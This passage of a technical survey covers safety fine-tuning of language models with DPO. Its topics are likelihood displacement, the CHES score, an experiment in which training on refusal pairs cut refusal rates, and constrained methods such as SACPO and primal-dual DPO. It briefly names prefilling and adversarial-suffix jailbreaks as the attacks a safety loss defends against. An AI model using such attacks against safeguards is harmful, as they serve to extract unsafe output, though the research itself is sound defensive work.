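⟨W₊, W₋⟩ + Σ_z π(z|x) ⟨W_z, W₊ − W₋⟩

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product and the sum runs over all other tokens. The first term is large when the two answers have similar unembeddings. The second is large when tokens that are already likely point in the direction of the step.

The unembeddings also change during training, and this part of the update always favours the preferred token. Razin and colleagues prove that if h stayed fixed, the preferred token could never lose probability. This counts against Ren and Sutherland's rival account, the "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of one response mostly raises that of whichever token is already likely. Ren and Sutherland derived the effect for a model with fixed h, where displacement cannot occur.

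Measurements on the real models fit the geometric account. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the component of W₊ − W₋ along "No" has a length of 0.16, while the perpendicular component has a length of 3.14, so almost all of the step is unrelated to the meaning of "No". The perpendicular component was larger in all six cases in the table above.

### The CHES score

In a longer response the network produces a hidden embedding before every token. Write S₊ for the sum of these vectors over the preferred response and S₋ for their sum over the dispreferred one. The *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score is

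CHES = ⟨S₊, S₋⟩ − ‖S₊‖²

Training lowers the probability of the dispreferred response, which also lowers the probability of responses with similar embeddings. The first term measures how much of this decrease reaches the preferred response, and the second measures how much the preferred response gains from its own half of the gradient. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. With S₊ = (2, 1), the score is −8 for S₋ = (−2, 1), −1 for S₋ = (1, 2) and +5 for S₋ = (4, 2).

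The score simplifies the theory behind it. In the full formula, each pair of embeddings has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's next-token probabilities. About 69% of these coefficients were positive on average, so Razin and colleagues set them all to 1. The theory also treats hidden embeddings as free parameters rather than outputs of a network, and it describes only the direction of change at a given moment.

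They tested the score on two public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. For each model, they ranked the pairs by CHES score, took 512 pairs from around each of five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, the preferred responses' log-probabilities always fell more in groups with higher scores, and they rose in the groups with low scores. Two simpler measures did not predict the fall: the edit distance between the two responses, which Pal and colleagues had proposed as the cause in 2024, and the inner product of their final hidden embeddings.

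Length accounts for part of this success. More than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings in Llama-3-8B were positive, so a longer dispreferred response adds more positive terms to the score. The pairs with the highest scores tended to have a longer dispreferred response. The researchers didn't test the difference in length alone as a predictor, so it's unclear how much the embeddings add. To filter data, they used a length-normalised version of the score, which replaces the sums S₊ and S₋ with averages.

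### Training on refusals that reduced refusals

Their most important safety experiment aimed to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. The 435 requests came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of prompts that a safe model should decline, and 85% of them were used for training. Each model wrote two responses to every request. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not, and a refusal was always preferred to an answer that complied. If both responses refused or both complied, a general-purpose reward model chose the preferred one.

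After one pass through this data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training requests, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Refusal rates on the held-out requests fell by similar amounts. With about 370 pairs and batches of 32, the pass took roughly a dozen updates. The data contained no reward for helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the result.

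In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Training on these pairs can weaken refusal even though both answers are safe. The label contains no information about whether to refuse, and might only rank a refusal with an explanation above a curt one. Both responses use the features that make the model refuse, so making the worse one less likely weakens those features, and raising the better one may not make up for it. The loss can decrease even when both refusals become less likely, as long as the worse one's probability falls by a larger factor. When a pair instead contains a preferred refusal and a compliant answer, the loss weakens the features that make the model comply.

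Each response in the data is too improbable to matter by itself. A particular refusal of 100 tokens might have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, so reducing it to zero would free almost no probability for other responses. The refusal rate fell by 41 points, so the model must have become less likely to give thousands of other refusals that no pair contained. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) analyzes a single gradient step, in which DPO doesn't update responses that never appear in the data, and suggests that spillover between responses of similar meaning may cause displacement.

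Razin and colleagues also trained separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two compliant answers. Each set lowered the refusal rate about as much as the full dataset did. Breaking ties at random instead of with the reward model made little difference.

### Choosing more distinct pairs

The first remedy was to remove the pairs most likely to cause displacement. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised the refusal rate above its starting point. Most of these pairs contrasted a refusal with a compliant answer. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals fell again when more were kept.

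The filter kept only 5 percent of the 370 pairs, about 18, which is less than one batch, so the filtered run was also far shorter than the full one. A shorter run alone would do less damage, but it wouldn't raise the refusal rate, so the choice of pairs must have helped. The results suggest a simpler rule, dropping every pair whose two responses have the same safety label, but the researchers did not test it.

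They also trained on "gold" pairs of responses from many different models. Human labellers had confirmed that one response in each pair was a refusal and the other was not. With these pairs, the preferred responses gained probability and the refusal rate did not drop. The learning rate was a fifth of that in the original experiment, so the better data may not be the only cause.

Filtering can remove pairs whose responses are similar but differ in an important detail, such as a wrong dose in otherwise sound medical advice. This problem doesn't show up in a small refusal dataset. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs and reports better results from keeping them and changing how and when the model trains on them.

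### Holding up the preferred response

The other remedies change the loss. The simplest adds a supervised term, −λ log π(y_w|x), which the previous section introduced as a form of pessimism about poorly covered answers. Razin and colleagues show that this term also counters displacement more directly, by adding λ‖∇log π(y_w|x)‖² to the rate at which the preferred response's log-probability changes. This addition is never negative, but if λ is small it may not offset the effects that lower the probability. In the refusal experiment, the term prevented the drop but raised refusals less than filtering did, even with λ chosen from three values to give the highest refusal rate.

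DPOP, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies pressure only when the preferred response falls below its reference probability. It replaces the reward margin with

β [log-ratio(y_w) − log-ratio(y_l) − λ max(0, −log-ratio(y_w))]

For log-ratios of +2 and −3, the new term is zero and the loss stays at 0.474. For −4 and −9 with λ = 5, the margin becomes 0.1 × (5 − 20) = −1.5 and the loss rises to 1.70. DPOP therefore distinguishes two outcomes that DPO treats as equal. The preferred answer can still lose probability, however, because log-ratios of −4 and −29 would bring the loss back to 0.474. Razin and colleagues confirm theoretically that the extra weight in this kind of loss helps, but their refusal experiment tested only the plain supervised term.

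Keeping the probability of preferred responses from falling can reduce quality. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, plain DPO on Llama-3-8B scored 9.37 and 16.77 on two measures of alignment performance, while DPO with a supervised term scored 4.25 and 8.45. Cal-DPO, which calibrates the implicit reward to keep the preferred response's reward from falling, did about as badly, at 4.56 and 7.45. These are baselines in a paper that promotes a different method, but they suggest that a term which prevents displacement on refusals can hurt performance on general instruction data.

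*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in DPO's derivation with another divergence. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, reduced displacement on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and was competitive with DPO on standard benchmarks. The paper proves that a certain condition on the divergence is necessary to prevent displacement, but does not prove that it is sufficient.

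### Separating refusal from unlearning

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, give up the comparison between the two responses altogether. Their loss, DOOR, has one term for the safe response y_s and another for the harmful response y_h:

−log π(y_s | x, start of y_h) − (2/β) log σ(−β log(π(y_h|x) / π_ref(y_h|x)))

The first term trains the model to refuse even after the first few tokens of a harmful answer. This defends against *prefilling*, an attack that starts the model's response with those tokens to get the model to continue. The second term lowers the probability of the harmful answer, and its effect weakens as that probability falls.

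DPO applies a single weight to both responses, so training on a pair can nearly stop once the harmful response becomes rare, even if the refusal is no more likely than before. DOOR keeps the refusal at full weight however rare the harmful response becomes. Its variant W-DOOR gives extra weight to the tokens that matter most for a refusal, such as "Sorry" or "However".

On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, the researchers report large reductions in successful attacks, particularly from prefilling and from adversarial suffixes, which are strings an attacker appends to a request. Their baselines included DPO with the same partly harmful prompts, so the extra data alone does not explain the difference. A jailbroken copy of the model wrote the harmful answers, so each pair contrasted a refusal with real compliance. The results therefore provide little evidence about pairs of similar refusals.

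### Balanced DPO and an apparent contradiction

Balanced DPO (B-DPO), from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, multiplies the two log-ratios in the DPO loss by separate weights. The weights depend on how much the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about each response. The researchers estimate this quantity, I, by subtracting the average entropy per token with the prompt from the average entropy without it. The weight of the preferred response is

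λ_w = 2 I_l^α / (I_w^α + I_l^α)

and that of the dispreferred one is λ_l = 2 − λ_w. With their setting of α = 1.5, a preferred response with twice the I of its rival gets a weight of 0.52, and the rival gets 1.48. A further factor keeps the overall size of the gradient the same as in DPO.

Three 7-billion-parameter models were trained on 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, half of them with unsafe prompts. The table gives the percentage of safe responses on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests. CPO is a loss that includes a supervised term and uses no reference model.

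| Model | Before training | DPO | CPO | B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 80.5 | 84.0 | 83.7 | 92.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 47.1 | 70.3 | 51.4 | 73.5 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 70.8 | 85.6 |

B-DPO also performed best against two automated attacks on all three models, though with samples of only 25 and 50 requests. On Qwen2, the weights alone raised DPO's score by 1.3 points and the scaling factor alone by 2.6, but together they raised it by 8. The safety tests used only harmful requests, so a model that refused too much would not have lost points.

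These results seem to conflict with the remedies above. For unsafe prompts, the models usually had the higher I for the safe response, so B-DPO gives that response less weight than the harmful one, whereas DPOP gives the preferred response more. According to Razin and colleagues' analysis, a smaller weight on the preferred response adds downward pressure on its probability and should make displacement worse. The type of pair may explain the conflict. For unsafe prompts, each pair contrasts a safe response with an unsafe one. Displacement is less likely in such pairs, and pushing harder against the unsafe response helps somewhat. This explanation is a conjecture, because the B-DPO experiments did not measure the probability of the preferred responses. B-DPO targets overfitting, and the results don't show whether it reduces or worsens displacement.

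### When the loss of probability is harmless

In the single-prompt experiment, Llama-3-8B's probability of answering "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability went to other spellings of "yes", which no user would mind. The same can happen with long answers. A question about gardening has many good responses, so it hardly matters if the model moves from one wording to another. Razin and colleagues take DPO's success on general instruction following as a sign that displacement is often benign there.

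Displacement is more likely to do harm in mathematics, because only a few responses are correct and probability that leaves them usually goes to wrong ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four earlier papers that found DPO tends to lower performance on maths and reasoning. For refusals, displacement could easily be benign because there are many ways to decline a request, but compliance is always a close alternative.

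Telling the cases apart requires measuring where the probability goes. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a protocol that tracks the log-probabilities of the preferred response and of paraphrased and reformatted versions of it. If the paraphrases stay about as likely while the original becomes less likely, the change is probably benign. For safety training, a direct test is to sample responses to unsafe prompts during training and count the refusals.

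### Evidence from later work

Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirm that the effect exists. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds it on test data as well as on the training pairs. It links the effect to how developers build datasets. Several models answer the same prompt and GPT-4 picks a winner and a loser, so the two responses are often similar in meaning. *ACPO* (2026) reports a related pattern in models that process images and text. Under DPO, the preferred response's implicit reward rose early in training, then declined to about +2, while the dispreferred response's fell to −25. *ACPO* treats this as displacement, but a positive implicit reward means that the preferred response is still more likely than under the reference model. The result therefore does not meet Razin and colleagues' definition of displacement, which compares the model before and after training.

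Other findings limit how much improvement to expect from a repair. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports little decline in the probability of preferred responses under a DPO loss with a supervised term, but does not test whether the probability would decline without that term. It also cites a comparison by Li (2026) in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed plain DPO after correction for multiple tests.

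It is unclear how model size affects this problem. Razin and colleagues' largest model has 8 billion parameters, and DOOR, B-DPO and SquaredPO were tested on models in the same size range. The geometric argument does not depend on size, but a larger model might separate the features of refusing from the features of style more cleanly. Lowering the probability of one refusal would then lower the probability of another by less.

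*On-policy* data, meaning responses from the model being trained, does not prevent displacement. The refusal experiment used such data, which may have worsened displacement because a model that is already fairly safe mostly produces pairs of refusals. The gold pairs from other models caused no displacement. However, the researchers sampled the on-policy responses only once, before training began. Online DPO, which samples new pairs during training, should correct the drift as long as the judge prefers refusals, but a judge that rates only helpfulness would reinforce it.

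## Adding an expected-cost constraint for safety

A preference label records which response the labeller preferred, but not why. Suppose labellers deduct one point for harm when they compare the two responses from the derivation's example. A, the safe and helpful answer, has a reward of 1. B, the unsafe and more detailed one, has a reward of 2, which the deduction lowers to 1. The labels then split evenly, as they would for two harmless answers of equal quality. Nobody can work out from these labels how harmful B was, or use them to train a policy with a stricter deduction of two points.

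Asking labelers only about helpfulness makes the labels clearer, but DPO can then favor harmful answers. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the most helpful answer to a dangerous prompt is often the most unsafe one. In the example, training on helpfulness alone raised B's probability from 0.2 to 0.471. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) found the same tendency in real models. DPO on helpfulness labels made models based on Llama 2 and Pythia significantly more harmful, though it hardly changed the harmlessness of Alpaca-7B, the paper's main test model.

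### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) addressed this with *Safe RLHF*, which collects two kinds of comparison. Annotators say which of two responses is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful. The helpfulness labels train a reward model r, and the harm labels train a cost model c with the same Bradley-Terry loss. PPO then looks for the policy that solves

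maximise E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π || π_ref), subject to E[c(x,y)] ≤ d

where the averages run over prompts and the policy's own responses, and d is the highest average cost that the developer accepts.

Comparisons alone cannot show whether a policy meets the cost limit, so annotators also have to label single responses as safe or unsafe. *Primal-Dual Direct Preference Optimization for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) assumes that an annotator calls a response unsafe with probability σ(c), where c is the response's cost. Under this assumption, half of annotators would call a response with cost 0 unsafe, and about 5% would call one with cost −3 unsafe.

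Most of the work in this section uses the *PKU-SafeRLHF* dataset. Each entry contains a prompt and two responses, ranked separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness ranking depends on clarity, relevance and overall quality, and the harmlessness ranking on 14 categories of risk. Each response is also labeled safe or unsafe. The commonly used version has about 27,000 training entries and 3,000 test entries.

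Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and a policy, and adjusts the balance between reward and cost during PPO. Wachi and colleagues describe it as more complex and less stable than ordinary RLHF, and say it often produces models that are harmless but unhelpful. These drawbacks led several groups to look for a version based on DPO.

### The Lagrangian and its optimum

The usual way to handle such a limit is to put a price on cost. The *Lagrangian* subtracts λ for every unit by which the average cost exceeds d:

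L(π, λ) = E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π || π_ref) − λ(E[c(x,y)] − d)

The number λ ≥ 0 is the *Lagrange multiplier*. Collecting the terms under the average gives

L(π, λ) = E[r(x,y) − λc(x,y)] − β KL(π || π_ref) + λd

For a fixed λ, the last term is constant. The rest is the objective that the report derived DPO from, with r − λc in place of r. The same derivation therefore gives the best policy:

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x,y) − λc(x,y))/β) / Z_λ(x)

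where Z_λ(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1.

In the example, let the costs of A, B and C be 0, 1 and 0, and keep β = 1. At λ = 2, the combined scores r − λc are 1, 0 and 0. Multiplying the reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 by the exponentials of these scores gives 1.359, 0.2 and 0.3, which sum to 1.859. Dividing by this sum gives probabilities of 0.731, 0.108 and 0.161. Only B has a nonzero cost, and that cost is 1, so the average cost equals B's probability, 0.108.

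| λ | π(A): safe and helpful | π(B): unsafe, equal to the average cost | π(C): refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.433 | 0.471 | 0.096 |
| 1 | 0.617 | 0.247 | 0.136 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.108 | 0.161 |
| 4 | 0.806 | 0.016 | 0.178 |
| 8 | 0.819 | 0.0003 | 0.181 |

The penalty also reverses a ranking from the derivation section, where the best policy that never gives B had a lower objective value than the unchanged reference model. At λ = 2, the reference model's value falls from 0.9 to 0.5 because one in five of its answers is unsafe, while the value of the policy without B stays at 0.506.

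If the unconstrained policy already meets the limit, λ is 0. Otherwise, the right λ is the one at which the average cost equals d. To see why, let J be the original objective and suppose π_λ has average cost d. Then any policy π within the limit satisfies J(π) ≤ L(π, λ) ≤ L(π_λ, λ) = J(π_λ). The first inequality holds because the term L adds to J is not negative for such a policy, the second because π_λ maximises L, and the equality because the added term is zero when the average cost is d. So no policy within the limit has a higher J than π_λ. For d = 0.1 in the example, the multiplier is 2.08 and the objective is 0.820, compared with 1.143 without a limit.

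A finite multiplier exists if some policy has an average cost strictly below d, a requirement called the *Slater condition*. Wachi and colleagues consider it easy to meet because a policy can always refuse. But whether it holds depends on the scale of the costs. In the example, no cost is negative, so no policy has an average cost below d = 0, and no finite λ reduces B's probability to zero.

### Aligning for reward first and for safety second

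DPO cannot train π_λ directly from the available labels, because nobody compared responses by r − λc. Wachi and colleagues solve this with *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Policy Optimization* (SACPO). It relies on the fact that the exponential of a sum is a product:

exp((r − λc)/β) = exp(r/β) · exp(−λc/β)

Multiplying π_ref by the first factor and rescaling gives π_r, the policy that ordinary DPO aims for with helpfulness labels. The constrained optimum is therefore

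π_λ(y|x) = π_r(y|x) exp(−λc(x,y)/β) / Y(x)

where Y(x) is another constant for each prompt. This has the same form as the optimum in the derivation section, with −c as the reward, π_r as the reference model and β/λ as the KL coefficient. A second round of DPO can therefore start from π_r. For a pair in which annotators judged y_s safer and y_u less safe, its loss is

−log σ((β/λ) [log(π(y_s|x)/π_r(y_s|x)) − log(π(y_u|x)/π_r(y_u|x))])

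In the example, the first round gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.433, 0.471 and 0.096. The second multiplies B's probability by exp(−2), or 0.135, which reduces it to 0.064, and leaves the other two unchanged. Dividing all three by their sum, 0.593, gives 0.731, 0.108 and 0.161 again. A remains 4.5 times as likely as C because neither has any cost. Safety training in this ideal form does not favour refusals over safe, helpful answers.

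In theory, the order of the two rounds does not affect the result, because multiplication is commutative. The factorisation requires the particular KL divergence used here. Other divergences, including those used in some fixes to DPO, generally give an optimum without this exponential form.

SACPO is appealing in practice because its two rounds can use different prompts, labels and losses. For example, one round can use *Kahneman-Tversky optimisation* (KTO), which learns from single responses marked good or bad. A developer can also test the model after each round, or skip the first round and start from a public model. Any policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so the second round always solves some constrained problem, but a developer who starts from a public model doesn't know which reward that problem contains.

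### How each method finds the multiplier

SACPO needs a value for β/λ but has no procedure for finding it. Wachi and colleagues tried four values and compared the resulting models. They also propose a shortcut, P-SACPO, which averages the network weights of the helpfulness-aligned policy and a second policy trained with a deliberately large λ. Averaging the two policies' log-probabilities with coefficients 1 − q and q, then normalizing, would give exactly the optimal policy for q times the large λ. Averaging network weights can only approximate that policy, but it takes almost no computation.

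The other methods use the average cost to adjust λ. The maximum of the Lagrangian over policies is known as the *dual function*:

D(λ) = E[β log Z_λ(x)] + λd

Here the average is over prompts. Its slope is d minus the average cost of π_λ, and its minimum over λ ≥ 0 is at the right multiplier. This leads to a simple rule:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(average cost − d))

where η is a step size. With d = 0.1, η = 5 and a start at λ = 0, the example goes through 1.86, 1.97 and 2.02 on its way to 2.08. The difficulty is that every step requires the average cost of a different optimal policy.

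*Constrained DPO* (C-DPO), which Liu, Sun and Zheng proposed in 2024, trains a policy for each λ. It first fits a reward model and a cost model, then uses them to relabel the pairs according to r − λc. In the example, relabelling would favour A over B 27% of the time at λ = 0, 50% at λ = 1 and 73% at λ = 2. DPO trains the policy on the new labels, the rule updates λ, and the cycle repeats. Wachi and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation and that noisy evaluations of the policy make learning unstable.

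Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) avoid the repeated training with CAN, a method for one-shot safety alignment. Z_λ(x) is the average of exp((r − λc)/β) over the reference model's responses, so samples from that model are enough to estimate D(λ). CAN first uses these samples to find the multiplier, then trains the constrained policy once. The MoCAN variant takes r and c from a reward model and a cost model, while PeCAN takes them from two policies, one aligned for reward and one for safety.

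However, the samples have to include the highest-scoring responses. At β = 0.1, a response that scores one point above the rest gets about 22,000 times as much weight in the average as each of the others. If such a response is rare under the reference model, a modest sample will probably miss it, and the estimate of λ will be wrong.

Primal-dual DPO (PD-DPO), the method of Du and colleagues, aims to update λ without a reward or cost model. It first trains π_r with ordinary DPO. For each λ, it then trains on the cost pairs with a loss that contains

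(β/λ) [log-ratio_r(y_u) − log-ratio(y_u) − log-ratio_r(y_s) + log-ratio(y_s)]

where log-ratio_r belongs to π_r and log-ratio to the policy in training, both measured against the original reference model. Du and colleagues call this a rearranged Lagrangian objective. But log π_ref appears twice for each response with opposite signs, so it cancels, and SACPO's second-round loss remains. What PD-DPO adds is the way it chooses λ.

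PD-DPO samples responses from each policy, and several annotators label each response safe or unsafe. If a share p of them label a response unsafe, its estimated cost is log(p/(1 − p)), the inverse of σ applied to p. The update rule uses the average of these estimates. The formula gives an infinite cost when all annotators agree, so the procedure needs many judgements per response, especially for responses that nearly everyone considers safe.

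### What the convergence results assume

| Method | Models to train | How it sets λ | What its guarantee assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Reward model, cost model, policy | Updates during PPO | No guarantee for the final policy |
| C-DPO | Reward model, cost model, policy | Updates between rounds of DPO | No guarantee for the final policy |
| CAN | Reward and cost models, or two policies in their place, then the final policy | Computes it in advance | Bradley-Terry labels, the Slater condition, and an optimal policy that meets the limit under the estimated costs |
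| SACPO | Helpfulness-aligned policy, final policy | By trial | Linear reward and safety functions, the Slater condition, and a λ close to the right one |
| PD-DPO | Helpfulness-aligned policy, one policy for each λ | Updates between rounds of DPO | Bradley-Terry labels, the Slater condition with a known bound on λ, and data that covers the relevant responses |

The entries on the rival methods mostly follow a comparison by Du and colleagues, who favour their own method. They regard CAN's last assumption as hard to check because it concerns a policy that nobody has. They also object that SACPO's guarantee depends on the gap between the λ it uses and the right one, a gap they say can be unbounded. Wachi and colleagues, however, show that the right λ is at most the objective value lost by using a safe policy, divided by how far that policy's cost lies below the limit. Their theorem keeps the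 chosen λ within the same range. The gap still matters a great deal because it appears inside an exponential.

PD-DPO's guarantee covers both the shortfall in the objective and the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit. Part of each error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of updates to λ. The rest comes from estimating costs and from gaps in the preference data. If the data doesn't cover the responses the policies give, both errors can be unbounded. Du and colleagues also describe a version that removes this dependence on coverage by collecting new pairs and adding a bonus for unfamiliar responses.

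Both bounds depend on the number of possible prompt-response pairs, because the theory gives each pair its own reward and cost. The theorems therefore show that the procedure is sound for a small table of responses, but they give no useful figure for a language model, which has far too many possible responses. Du and colleagues leave the extension to realistic policies for future work. The guarantee also applies to a policy drawn at random from the K policies trained during the procedure, so an individual policy may still exceed the cost limit.

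The duality argument assumes that a policy can be any distribution. A neural network can represent only some distributions, so its best policy within the cost limit may have a lower objective than the minimum of D(λ). Zhang, Li, Hounie and colleagues (2025) studied this gap for a multi-round extension of CAN. According to Du and colleagues, the 2025 result assumes that the gap caused by the network is bounded and that the dual function is strongly convex.

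### How SACPO performed

Wachi and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter assistant, on PKU-SafeRLHF. Each round of training took about an hour on eight A100 GPUs. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with those of the original supervised fine-tuned model. Wachi and colleagues used 129 harmless prompts from AlpacaEval to test helpfulness and 83 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers to test harmlessness. The Safe RLHF baseline is Beaver-7B v1.0, a public model trained under the same conditions. The figures are win rates in percent, so the original model scores 50.

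| Training | β/λ | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | – | 59.6 | 69.2 |
| DPO on helpfulness only | – | 79.2 | 49.0 |
| DPO on safety only | – | 60.5 | 81.1 |
| DPO on helpfulness, then safety | 0.1 | 73.1 | 57.2 |
| DPO on helpfulness, then safety | 0.05 | 72.2 | 69.7 |
| DPO on helpfulness, then safety | 0.025 | 68.5 | 80.5 |
| DPO on helpfulness, then safety | 0.01 | 62.7 | 79.3 |
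| KTO on helpfulness, then DPO on safety | 0.025 | 72.5 | 78.9 |
| P-SACPO with q = 0.75 | 0.01 | 76.4 | 76.8 |

At β/λ = 0.025, SACPO beat Safe RLHF by 9 points on helpfulness and 11 on harmlessness. It was about as harmless as the model trained on safety labels alone and 8 points more helpful, so it kept a useful amount of the helpfulness gained before safety training. Lowering β/λ mostly reduced helpfulness and increased harmlessness, as the theory predicts, but going from 0.025 to 0.01 reduced helpfulness without improving safety.

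P-SACPO did even better on the two measures together. Merging independently trained helpfulness-only and safety-only models reached 69.4 and 69.0 at the safest setting. This suggests that stepwise training helps beyond the effect of merging.

The reported standard deviations are mostly around one point, but they come from having GPT-4 judge the same answers three times, so they don't include variation from the choice of prompts. With 83 prompts, a win rate near 80% has a margin of error of about 9 points. The lead over Safe RLHF is therefore plausible, but the differences between neighbouring settings are not reliable.

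Two results went against the theory. Using KTO for the safety round failed, with harmlessness between 45.4 and 53.0 at all four settings, and Wachi and colleagues could only guess that KTO doesn't suit safety training. Reversing the order of the rounds usually gave comparable models, but at β/λ = 0.01 helpfulness fell to 42.8 and harmlessness to 69.6. Wachi and colleagues suspect that the network could not represent the required policy or that training stopped short of the minimum. The derivation assumes that neither problem occurs with DPO.

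The experiment also had no limit d and no measurement of average cost. It shows that SACPO can move a model along the trade-off between helpfulness and harm, but not that the model meets a constraint.

### How primal-dual DPO performed

Du and colleagues started from the same Alpaca-7B model and dataset, and tested two simplified versions of their method. One kept λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The other started from the model with λ = 2 and adjusted λ during 20 more training steps. Human feedback at every step would have been expensive, so they estimated the policy's cost with a public cost model from the Safe RLHF project. The adaptive version therefore lost the advantage of not needing a cost model, although they didn't have to train one themselves.

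GPT-4 compared the models on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts. With λ fixed at 3, PD-DPO ranked above SACPO, PeCAN and SafeDPO (covered in the next section), and about level with P-SACPO. The adaptive version ranked above P-SACPO. Beaver-7B v3.0, the latest Safe RLHF model, ranked above all of them, but it needed several rounds of data collection and eight 80 GB GPUs. PD-DPO with fixed λ ran on a single 96 GB GPU.

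In this comparison, GPT-4 tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the models it rated as safer. Du and colleagues think this is because nearly all the test questions touch on safety, and GPT-4 may rate a safe answer to such a question as more helpful. Wachi and colleagues had noticed the same bias, so they measured helpfulness on harmless prompts.

Scoring with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models gives different results. Harmlessness here is the negative of the average cost, so higher is better in both columns.

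| Version of PD-DPO | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 3, all helpfulness pairs | 10.60 | 0.14 |
| λ = 3, 10% of helpfulness pairs | 11.51 | −0.02 |
| λ = 3, 1% of helpfulness pairs | 12.12 | −0.69 |
| Adaptive λ, limit 1.4 | 2.47 | −12.34 |
| Adaptive λ, limit 1.495 | −3.05 | −9.96 |
| Adaptive λ, limit 1.5 | −4.54 | −4.26 |
| Adaptive λ, limit 1.6 | −5.63 | 1.66 |

A looser limit made the model more helpful and less safe, as expected. But raising the limit by 0.005, from 1.495 to 1.5, changed the helpfulness score by 5.7 points. A developer would find it hard to choose a limit in advance if the result is this sensitive to it.

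Du and colleagues chose a limit of 1.495 as the best compromise. By these scores, the model with λ fixed at 3 was better on both measures than the adaptive model at that limit. GPT-4 had ranked the adaptive model higher, so the case for adjusting λ depends on which evaluation one trusts. The cost model used in training was also different from the one used to score the results, and a policy can satisfy the limit under one cost model but be scored as considerably more harmful by another.

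### How errors pass from one round to the next

The safety round measures every change against π_r, so it keeps any errors from the helpfulness round. Suppose the helpfulness round estimates B's reward as 3 when it should be 2. Even a perfect safety round with λ = 2 then gives B a probability of 0.247 instead of the correct 0.108. The mistake doesn't show up in the safety loss, which is at its minimum. At β = 0.1, the same one-point error would multiply B's odds by about 22,000.

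Wachi and colleagues' theorems show the same sensitivity. Their bounds on lost reward and excess cost contain the factor

exp((2/β) [α(U_r + λ*U_c) + B|λ* − λ̂|])

U_r and U_c measure how poorly the helpfulness and safety data cover a response, and α scales them into errors in reward and cost. λ* is the right multiplier, λ̂ is the one in use, and B is a bound on the size of the estimated safety function. With β at 0.1, the factor is 7.4 if the bracket comes to 0.1 and about 22,000 if it comes to 0.5. These are upper bounds and real errors may be far smaller, but a small β clearly leaves less room for error.

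Training PD-DPO's first round on only 1% of the helpfulness pairs, about 270, lowered the final helpfulness score by 0.8 and raised harmlessness by 1.5. A poorer first round therefore does affect the final policy, though in this case the loss in helpfulness was small. One likely reason for the gain in safety is that a policy trained on so few pairs moved less towards helpful but harmful answers, so the safety round had less to undo.

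Both rounds also have DPO's weaknesses. When labels are unanimous, β/λ limits the safety round less than the formula suggests. The harmlessness ranking includes pairs in which both responses are safe, and training on them could cause likelihood displacement, as it did when Razin and colleagues trained on pairs of refusals. The SACPO and PD-DPO experiments didn't track the probability of the safer responses, so it's unclear how often this happened.

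### What an average constraint permits

Even a policy that meets the limit exactly can give harmful answers. At any finite λ, the optimal policy gives B some probability, because an exponential is never zero. In the example, reducing B to one answer in a thousand takes λ = 6.8, and reducing it to one in a million takes λ = 13.7.

If costs can be negative, safe answers can offset dangerous ones. If each safe answer has a cost of −1 and each dangerous one has a cost of +9, a policy that gives dangerous answers 10% of the time has an average cost of 0. The average is also taken over all prompts, so harmful answers to rare prompts can barely raise it. If one prompt in a hundred asks for help with a crime, a policy that always helps, at a cost of 1, and has a cost of 0 on every other prompt has an average cost of only 0.01.

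Using a single multiplier for all prompts adds to this problem, because the remaining harmful answers are concentrated on the prompts where they bring the most reward. On a prompt where B's reward is 4 instead of 2, λ = 2 leaves B with probability 0.471, the same as on the original prompt without the constraint.

Wachi and colleagues print sample responses to a prompt asking how to publish someone's private details online. The P-SACPO model with q = 0.75 generated a warning about the dangers, followed by steps to consider, such as getting the person's consent. The SACPO model with β/λ = 0.01 generated advice against publishing the details at all, although the two models had similar harmlessness scores overall.

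Du and colleagues start by requiring every response the policy can give to have a cost of at most 0. They then constrain the average cost instead, because the stricter requirement is hard to solve with neural networks. Lowering the limit d reduces total harm, but the constraint is still risk-neutral, so it can't distinguish frequent mild harm from rare severe harm when the average cost is the same. Distinguishing them requires a constraint on the tail of the cost distribution.

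## Excluding unsafe answers by relabelling preference pairs

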